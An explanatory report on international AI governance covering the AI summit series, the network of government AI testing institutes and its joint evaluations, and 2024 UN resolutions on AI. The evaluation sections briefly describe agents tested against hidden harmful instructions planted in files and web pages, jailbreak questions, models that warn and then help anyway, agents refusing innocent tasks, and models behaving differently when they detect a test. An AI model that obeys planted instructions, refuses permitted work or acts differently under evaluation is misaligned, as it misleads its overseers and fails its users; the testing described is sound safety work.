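The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme and bring in senior participants. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety therefore returns to the official description, but the emphasis is on how people use AI, whereas Bletchley was concerned with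 what the most capable models might do.

The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the following summit in 2028, according to a state news agency announcement in Aletihad, *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026).

### How the series continues, and why it keeps changing

The summit series has no charter or permanent staff, so it depends on governments volunteering to host and pay for each meeting. Switzerland plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In return, the host controls the programme and gets two days of international attention. These benefits have so far been enough to attract another government each time.

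Some continuity comes from overlap between hosts. The United Kingdom helped South Korea with the second summit, India co-chaired the third before hosting the fourth, and the Emirates will co-chair the fifth before hosting the sixth. Promises due by the next summit can also carry work forward, as the companies' promised frameworks did between Seoul and Paris. But a new host has no duty to follow up on promises obtained by an earlier one, and France did not return to the ministers' thresholds.

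Each host has chosen its own emphasis. Digital Watch's *Weekly #251 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) describes how the series moved from existential risk at Bletchley to a balance of innovation and security in Seoul, then to economic and social questions in Paris and to development and inclusion in New Delhi. The names changed too, from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Officials told ThePrint that the Swiss left out any such word and chose "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality.

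The summit hosts could make these changes without the other participants' consent. A host only has to write a different programme, whereas a government that wants to change a UN body's mandate has to negotiate a new resolution. Guests who dislike the programme can stay away or decline to sign. The series can therefore respond quickly to new interests, but work on a difficult subject can stop for a year or more because one host government finds something else more useful.

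### The Oxford Martin proposal

In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a plan by Velasco and colleagues to give the series more structure. They argued that the series had succeeded because it was flexible, but now depended too much on the skill and interests of each host. The 30 authors included Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and several think tanks, though they did not all support every recommendation. People who had organised the earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed the plan.

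They proposed to divide the summit into two tracks. The first would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. Members would qualify on criteria such as national AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulatory experience. The suggested list has the EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but none from Africa or Latin America. Leading AI companies would attend, possibly as observers. The second track would be open to a much wider group of countries and would look at how AI could serve the public interest, and the host would set its agenda.

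The Oxford plan would have made permanent what the British did informally at Bletchley, where a large group adopted a declaration and a smaller group then discussed testing with the companies. Unlike at Bletchley, the smaller group would have included China.

A committee of first-track members would maintain a multi-year roadmap and set that track's agenda. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika". Members would choose hosts two years ahead by voting on bids, rotating between regions where possible. A small permanent team would keep records and follow up on commitments, while the host supplied the other staff. Summits would remain annual, with technical and ministerial meetings between them.

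The plan acknowledged several risks. A club of leading AI countries would look exclusive, and its members might not agree on who qualified. A secretariat inside an existing organisation could lose the trust of non-members, such as China in the case of the OECD. It treated the political risk as the most serious. Hosts had put prime ministers and presidents behind the summits partly because they could shape them, so rules that limited a host's freedom might also reduce its enthusiasm.

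Eighteen months later, most of the plan had not been implemented. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up to the original memo, found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by hosts and an improvised secretariat. It again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings between summits.

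The choice of hosts has changed. The locations of the 2027 and 2028 summits are already known, and the Emirates had about two years' notice, as the memo recommended. The Emirates' role as co-chair in Geneva also resembles part of the troika. It's hard to know how much the memo influenced these changes, because hosts had shared the work since Seoul. Switzerland was not on the memo's suggested list of first-track members, so under the memo's rules it could not have hosted unless the other members had added it.

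The gaps between summits have also grown. About six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. Sixteen months will pass between New Delhi and Geneva.

### Did the series lose its focus or gain needed breadth?

Critics date the loss of focus to Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the summit for turning to "boosterism" when it should have faced the prospect of AI that matches human abilities across the board. The texts support at least the first half of this complaint. Catastrophic risk was central to the Bletchley Declaration and the subject of detailed work in Seoul. Governments dropped the work on thresholds in Paris and no longer addressed catastrophic risk in New Delhi.

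People who welcomed the broader agenda were more concerned with unequal access to AI. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres told the Paris summit that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world divided into AI "haves" and "have-nots". A meeting about how to test frontier models may seem remote to a government whose country has no leading AI company and little computing power. That government has more reason to attend if the programme also covers access, skills and jobs. The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 90, which shows that many more governments were willing to endorse the wider agenda.

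These numbers are easy to overvalue, because signing a declaration does not give a country a say in the next programme. The New Delhi text contains voluntary platforms for newer participants but no commitment of money or computing power. The Paris platform for public interest AI is a more substantial result, because its founders set it up to provide financing and technical help. The argument for broad participation would be stronger if the later summits had produced more like it.

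The UN General Assembly also offered a forum for broad discussion of AI, as has the new UN dialogue on AI since August 2025. The United States, China and the main developers much more rarely discussed the most capable models at the same event. By dropping their original focus on these models, the summits therefore gave up the part of their work that was hardest to replace.

France and India might not have been able to save that subject even if they had kept the agenda narrow. By February 2025 the American administration was openly hostile to talk of AI safety and would probably have refused to sign a second Bletchley Declaration. A broad, undemanding text may have been the only kind that could bring the United States back a year later. The Oxford plan's first track would face the same difficulty, since it needs Washington and Beijing to agree on an agenda about advanced AI. The Bletchley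 Declaration is still the only text from the summits on the risks of frontier AI that both governments have endorsed.

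## What does the network of AI safety institutes do?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government offices that test advanced AI in nine countries and the EU. Its members ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and in July 2026 they published their first guide for other evaluators. The tests mainly examined whether different teams would get the same result from the same model, and why they often did not. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

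### From the first institute to the San Francisco launch

The UK government launched the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Japan and Singapore had followed by mid-2024, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, lists steps the institutes might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests. It ends with a "shared ambition to develop an international network". It sets no duties, deadline or budget.

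The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, but only the EU represents them in the network. Kenya, the only African member, had not signed the statement.

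### Ten unequal members

Several members had no safety institute when they joined. Kenya sent officials from elsewhere in its government, France created its institute in January 2025, and Australia did not announce one until November 2025. The network's founding documents therefore refer to "institutes and government mandated offices".

The institutes differ most in their powers. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, obtain access to evaluate it, and restrict its availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. The British and American institutes are not regulators and rely on agreements with developers to test models before release.

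The institutes vary widely in funding and staff. Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress provided about $10 million for the American institute's first year. Larger institutes have generally led the joint tests, while others have translated questions, checked answers and analysed results. Small members have also made distinct contributions, such as the ten new tasks about fraud that Kenya wrote for the third joint test.

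### What the members agreed to do

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- testing, including joint exercises and common best practices;
- guidance, such as shared ways to interpret test results;
- inclusion, which means sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development.

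Each of the four comes with the qualification "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and members take part "in line with our mandates". Members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility.

The launch brought pledges of more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual abuse imagery. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, lists the donors in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Australia, South Korea and the United States pledged about $7 million, and foundations and an industry-backed fund pledged the rest. The network has no common budget, so each donor decides how to spend its share.

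These arrangements do not need a treaty, because each office's own government had already allowed it to study AI. In the first two exercises, the members chose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they did not need the developers' cooperation.

The network cannot demand access to an unreleased model or stop a company from releasing one. It also cannot make a member share results or follow its advice. Only a national or EU law, or a treaty, could create such powers. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

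### First test: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, to see whether three teams would report the same score. One benchmark contained school mathematics problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer in the text, to see whether the model would invent one. The institutes knew that both were too easy to distinguish between strong models.

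The results below are percentages from Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The reading score combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Mathematics, before debugging | Mathematics, after debugging | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

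The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers to find out why the mathematics scores differed. Their software had extracted final answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After the teams corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

The gap in reading scores was harder to remove because it came from a legitimate choice by the Americans, who had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. None of the three scores is wrong, but a minister who saw only the British score would have rated the model lower than a minister who saw only the American one. The teams concluded that evaluators should agree on their methods beforehand and report how much effort they put into improving a model's performance.

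The American institute also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which may be partly because all the worked examples in the instructions were in English.

### Second test: do safeguards work in other languages?

The next exercise, which members presented in Paris in February 2025, dealt more directly with safety. Singapore and Japan led a test of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The questions covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another language model graded the answers, and human reviewers then graded them separately.

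*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. It does not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaking, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English.

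The automated grader was less reliable than the overall scores suggested. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, often because a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. One question asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

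Translation caused other problems. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers against the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One question was meant to invite a breach of copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem is out of copyright in Canada. A test of harmful behaviour can therefore become a harmless request if it is translated literally.

These findings are tentative, because most languages had few reviewers and the published results come from a single run. The conclusion that automated graders need human checks is better supported, since the same problem appeared in the third exercise with different models.

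Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand, which tested Mistral Large on a set of hacking challenges and a French benchmark of 13,000 questions. This time the members agreed on instructions and software at the start. That made the results quicker to review than in the first exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members warned against treating the findings as a judgment on whether any model was unsafe or fit for release.

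### Third test: AI agents

The third exercise tested how agents behave when they use tools such as email or a web browser. Its results accompanied a network meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. It tested each of two unnamed models on 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden harmful instructions. The tools were simulated, so no money moved if an agent followed a request to send stolen funds.

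*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. These rates partly measure incompetence, so they are less alarming than they look beside the scores for ordinary questions in the second exercise. Agents often failed innocent tasks because they refused to help or could not work the tools. The members concluded that evaluators should record why an agent failed and examine each step it took, as well as the outcome.

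Two automated graders disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. France rewrote the graders' instructions and tried them on another model. South Korea tested models of different sizes and found that larger ones usually passed more often.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models as agents on two sets of hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of challenge set affected the score far more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that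 the result about text limits may not apply to more capable models. It also notes that faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate their abilities.

The United States helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis in the second. It was not a named participant in the third, although the testers used American code for one of the benchmarks.

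### Why did the network drop "safety" from its name?

The members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, which the American institute hosted. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. It organises joint work and leads the drafting of guidance, but it cannot give orders to the other institutes.

The members say the name reflects their long-term priorities and the need for measurement to keep up with AI. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also links the name change to public trust and the adoption of AI. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move from a narrower focus on "institutional safety frameworks" to rigorous evaluation.

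The joint tests partly support this explanation. From the beginning, the members had spent most of their time on how to measure models, and "measurement" and "evaluation" accurately describe that work.

Others mainly noticed that the new name dropped the word "safety". The regulatory news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. Two leading members had already changed their names for political reasons. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

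Statements by American officials show the change in the country's position. At the San Francisco launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that advancing AI as quickly as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do", according to TIME. Fifteen months later, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Center described its aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence".

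Politics is therefore the more convincing explanation for the name change. The network was already working on measurement and did not need to drop "safety", and the institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore have kept the word in their names. It is less clear that the change damaged the network's work. A neutral name may have helped to keep the United States involved, and American draft guidance became one of the main foundations for the network's next work.

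### The guide for evaluators

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement from San Diego. They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it, report uncertainty, and explain the main findings in language that policymakers can understand. They left five questions open, including whether a test should start from a theory of how a model's abilities could lead to real harm, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

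The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, as they completed their first best-practice document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises independent evaluators who use existing tests with automated grading. Several of its recommendations address problems from the joint exercises:

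- Evaluators should keep separate questions for the final score, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the total, and not look at them while improving their instructions to the model.
- They should record the settings they tried and explain their final choice.
- They should compare a sample of the automated grader's decisions with human judgments.
- They should read records of failed or strange answers, and check whether the model cheated, for example by finding the answers online.

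The guide also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Evaluators should report any sign of this, although a model may detect a test without showing any sign.

This advice is useful to a company or agency that is new to testing, but much less useful to a government deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI makes a person better at causing harm, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. The members say future guides may cover these subjects, and they have chosen agents as the next priority.

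Individual institutes have started on some of the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three papers that accompanied the guide. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test could change. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete product as well as the model inside it.

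### What the network loses without China

China did not sign the Seoul Statement of Intent and has never joined the network. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the institutes abroad, but it is not a member either.

Members can still test Chinese models once developers release them, as the American institute did in an evaluation of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025. But the network has no Chinese partner to share findings from before a release, repeat a worrying test, or explain how Chinese developers measure the same risk. The network's guide may become common practice among members' evaluators without affecting how some of the world's leading AI companies test their systems.

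The absence of a Chinese institute also weakens the network's testing, though this is a smaller problem. Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin tests in the second exercise, and Canada assessed the Cantonese answers. Their reviewers knew the languages, but a Chinese institute could have judged the answers against Chinese law and everyday life.

The network looks unlikely to invite China while the United States treats it as a way to counter authoritarian influence. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the two governments began a separate dialogue on AI in September 2026. For now, that dialogue is a more plausible place for them to discuss testing frontier models.

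## What did the UN General Assembly agree on AI in 2024?

The UN General Assembly adopted three main texts on civilian AI in 2024. The United States led negotiations on a March resolution on safe AI, and China led those on a July resolution on helping developing countries with AI. In September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology in which they promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The March and July resolutions created no bodies, and none of the three texts is legally binding.

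Diplomats negotiated each text with the next one in mind. In March the Assembly took note of an interim report by experts advising the Secretary-General and looked forward to the Compact. In July it reaffirmed the March resolution and looked forward to the experts' final report, which came out three days before the Compact.

### The American resolution

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the US government to lead work on an international framework for the technology. The Americans also took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in their resolution's title from the order, as *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* explains. American diplomats discussed the text with more than 120 countries, according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence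 towards Global Good*.

The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and many rich democracies, but not China. Ten days later the Assembly adopted the draft without a vote as resolution 78/265. By then 123 other countries, including China, had joined the United States as sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

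The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) says that trustworthy AI can speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for 2030 on poverty, health, education and other subjects. It also says that badly designed or misused AI can hold that progress back, for instance by spreading discrimination or widening the gap between rich and poor countries. By tying safety to development, the United States, which proposed the resolution, gave governments with no AI industry a reason to care about how other countries test their systems. The resolution covers only civilian AI.

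Much of the text is about access. The Assembly called on states to help developing countries with internet connections, computing power, data, technical training and finance. It also encouraged governments to take 17 kinds of measure at home, including:

- testing AI systems for risks before anyone uses them;
- giving users and outsiders a way to report faults, misuse and incidents afterwards;
- developing labels or watermarks for AI-generated content, where this is technically possible;
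- notifying people when AI affects decisions about them, and offering human review;
- studying the effects of AI on jobs and helping workers who lose out.

In the resolution's most demanding paragraph, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that put people's rights at undue risk. But each government decides for itself which systems these are, and no UN body reviews those decisions.

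The resolution contains goals and principles but no rules, so the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, was being generous when she said immediately after its adoption that the Assembly's members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". The Assembly did not start negotiations on a treaty, propose an institution or even ask the Secretary-General for a report. The resolution mentions advanced AI once, in a clause about sharing information, and does not discuss the catastrophic risks that governments had acknowledged at Bletchley four months earlier.

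The achievement of resolution 78/265 was its broad support. The United States and China both sponsored this general text on AI, and no UN member asked for a vote. By contrast, the United States had taken no part in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI.

### The Chinese resolution

China's resolution dealt with capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), Digital Watch's copy of the 25 June draft, lists 28 sponsors, nearly all from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of these, only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia had also sponsored the American draft from the start.

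The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311. More than 140 countries had sponsored it by then, after four rounds of consultations, according to China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The United States was not among the 28 original sponsors, but it supported the resolution, according to the headline of ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

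In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states agreed that all countries should have "equal opportunities" to develop and use AI. The same sentence protects intellectual property, so the principle does not entitle a poor country to another country's models or chips. Its suggestions include training courses, exchanges between officials, joint research laboratories and AI centres. The Assembly also encouraged governments and others to provide more finance, but did not set an amount.

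China had wanted to emphasise the UN's central role in AI governance, according to its ambassador, Fu Cong. The adopted wording is narrower. It supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, and says only that the UN has an important role in building AI capacity.

The resolution gave the Secretary-General one task, which was to report on the particular difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity and make recommendations. The report was due at the Assembly's eightieth session, which ran from September 2025 to September 2026. The Secretary-General had to prepare it "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the request provided no new money and did not require a separate document.

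China continued to promote AI capacity-building after the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. In September 2024, China and Zambia co-hosted a high-level meeting on the subject, which UN Web TV recorded as *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*.

### What did the two resolutions share?

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
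|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Sponsors of the draft | 55 | 28 |
| Sponsors at adoption | 124 | More than 140 |
| Main subject | Safe AI as a means to development | Skills, infrastructure and finance for developing countries |
| Treatment of risk | Specific measures, such as testing and incident reports | General warnings, and action against bias |
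| Business environment | A need for cooperation to make it fair | A call on the international community to make it fair |
| Report from the Secretary-General | None requested | One, on developing countries' difficulties |

The Chinese negotiators borrowed heavily from the American text. Both resolutions open with a promise to bridge the "artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". Both divide the life of an AI system into the same eleven stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". Both also recommend technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase meaning that owners don't have to share their technology.

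The American resolution includes "privacy preserving" in its definition of a trustworthy system. China's resolution repeats most of that definition but drops those words, and does not mention privacy anywhere else. It also leaves out the American measures on testing before release, incident reporting and human review. A resolution about capacity-building did not need to repeat all of these, so the gaps do not prove that China opposed them. But a government could carry out everything in the Chinese text and do very little about safety.

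The US resolution that the Assembly adopted in March recognised a need for more collaboration between governments, companies and researchers to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The July resolution uses the same words in a direct call on the international community. China could therefore cite wording from the US resolution against US policy. On the day the Assembly adopted the July resolution, Fu said that a ten-day-old American proposal to restrict and monitor US investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing did not foster an inclusive business environment.

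### Why did two rivals back each other's texts?

Fu said the resolutions were complementary. He called the American one "more general", said that China's focused on capacity-building, and thanked the United States for its positive role. His description of the texts is fair. The United States had already endorsed help for developing countries in March, so it could support the Chinese resolution without changing its position.

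The resolutions were also easy to support because neither required a government to spend money, transfer technology or let anyone inspect its AI companies. Both excluded military AI, on which a compromise would have been far harder.

Developing countries make up most of the Assembly's membership, and the United States and China both wanted their goodwill. Opposing a resolution to help these countries would have annoyed many states and gained the objector almost nothing. ABC News concluded that both governments were determined to be "key players" in shaping AI. Each could present itself as a leader by sponsoring its own resolution, which was more likely to pass unanimously if its rival did not object.

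Both countries also benefited. China's resolution repeated the United States' favourite phrase and included a commitment to human rights. China got a resolution devoted to the gap between North and South, in an organisation where it has more support than in groups of rich democracies. Attributing their support to these gains is partly guesswork, since governments rarely explain such decisions candidly. But the mutual support is unlikely to have reflected much trust, given Fu's attack on the investment rule, and the cooperation did not extend to chips or capital.

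### The advisory body's seven recommendations

While the two governments were negotiating their resolutions, a group of experts was preparing a more ambitious plan. Secretary-General António Guterres had formed this group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023. Its 39 members, from 33 countries, served in a personal capacity, and it held more than 50 consultation sessions across all regions, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

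The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024. The body identified three gaps in existing arrangements. Most countries had no part in the best-known initiatives, and 118 took part in none of the seven that the body examined. The initiatives were poorly coordinated, both with one another and inside the UN. Governments also had few ways to turn promises into results.

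The seven recommendations were meant to work together. A scientific panel would give all governments the same evidence about AI to discuss in a policy dialogue, much as climate negotiators use the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A standards exchange would clarify technical terms such as "fairness" and "transparency", which standards bodies use without agreed definitions. A network of training centres, a fund and a framework for sharing data would help poorer countries build their own AI systems. A small AI office close to the Secretary-General would coordinate the other six.

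The report also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one. The body described the report as a "majority consensus", meaning that not every member supported every point.

### What did the Global Digital Compact keep?

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. The last of the Compact's five objectives concerns AI. The others concern internet access and development, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, and data.

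The table compares the advisory body's recommendations with the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*.

| Recommendation | What the experts proposed | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts who report every year and warn of new risks | To establish a panel | Adopted, with the details left for later |
| Policy dialogue | Meetings of governments and others twice a year | To start a dialogue alongside existing UN meetings | Adopted, but with no fixed frequency |
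| Standards exchange | A new forum with a register of definitions and standards | To call on existing standards organisations to work together | Exchange dropped |
| Capacity network | Linked centres that offer training, expertise and data | To form partnerships and use existing UN programmes | Weakened |
| Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries with little AI capacity | To ask the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Reduced to a study |
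| Data framework | Common definitions and principles for AI data | To set up a working group on data governance in general | Replaced by a broader discussion |
| AI office | A small office in the UN Secretariat | To ask for a proposal for a digital office | Kept in a wider form |

A few days after the summit, the UN's Deputy Secretary-General said that governments had integrated many of the experts' recommendations into the Compact. This is true in the sense that the Compact covers the subjects of many recommendations, but governments committed to creating only two of the seven things the experts had asked for.

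The two proposals that survived were the easiest to accept, because governments can take part in a discussion or receive a scientific report without giving up any control over their own AI policy. A fund would have needed donors, and a standards exchange would have evaluated the work of organisations that already write standards, including the UN's own telecommunications agency, whose members prefer the current arrangement. The need for funding and the interests of existing standards bodies therefore probably explain more about which proposals survived than any objection to the experts' reasoning.

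The final report can't have had much influence on the Compact's wording, because negotiators had been revising the text for months when the report came out. They did have the interim report of December 2023, and they evidently knew about the proposed fund before the final report appeared, because the Compact refers to the fund by name. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed on how the panel and the dialogue would work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

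### How the wording changed

Successive drafts show governments narrowing their ambition for the AI chapter. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* included the objective to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". The next version, *Global Digital Compact Rev.1*, referred to strengthening international governance, which suggests improving what governments already do. The 26 June draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), still covered AI "and emerging technologies".

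By 11 July, the objective no longer covered other technologies. In the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), it was to "enhance international governance of Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of humanity". A promise limited to AI is easier to carry out, but governments would need a new mandate to do the same for another technology, such as quantum computing.

The diplomats leading the talks put the July draft under a "silence procedure", a common UN method in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, published by Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation. Governments disagreed most sharply about cross-border data flows and the military use of technology. The fourth revision went to the summit.

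The foundation also found that the language on human rights became vaguer between the zero draft and the final text. Civil society groups, including the World Wide Web Foundation and the CyberPeace Institute, had criticised the Compact's design, and critics complained that its objectives were not grounded firmly enough in human rights law. Consensus required vaguer language, which was probably worth accepting for the panel and dialogue because they needed broad support to be credible. The vagueness is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use the Compact to hold a particular government to account.

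### Which states objected?

The Pact nearly failed to win consensus when Russia proposed an amendment as the summit opened, with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria as co-sponsors. The amendment would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters that are essentially a state's internal affairs, a principle already in the UN Charter. Russia's representative also complained that an issue Russia had raised had not been discussed.

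The Republic of the Congo responded with a motion to take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so the Assembly did not vote on the amendment's content. Russia, the five co-sponsors of its amendment, and Sudan voted against the motion.

China, Algeria, Cuba, Malaysia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and nine other countries abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

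The vote showed some of the divisions that the year's unanimous decisions had hidden. Ten of the 28 original sponsors of China's AI resolution opposed the motion or abstained, while the Maldives was the only one of the 55 original sponsors of the American resolution to do so. But the amendment concerned sovereignty across the whole Pact, so the vote is poor evidence of governments' views on AI. The Congo, which proposed the motion, had been an early sponsor of the Chinese resolution.

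Despite China's abstention, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the Compact on 23 September, the day after the Assembly adopted it, and said China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for digital governance.

### The plan for a global fund

In July 2025 UN Secretary-General Guterres delivered *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the study that governments had requested in the Compact. It is separate from the report requested in China's resolution, though their subjects overlap.

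The study sorts countries into five tiers, from those with hardly any AI capacity to those that develop leading models. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Donors had announced large sums, including a $60 billion fund for Africa, but often without saying where the money would come from. Even if that fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing.

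Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries in the lowest tier acquire basic skills, computing power, data, models and a national strategy. Private investors are least likely to pay for these things in the poorest countries because the returns are too low. Two cheaper schemes would accompany the fund: a platform where donors coordinate their projects, and a service that matches countries with donated computing time or training.

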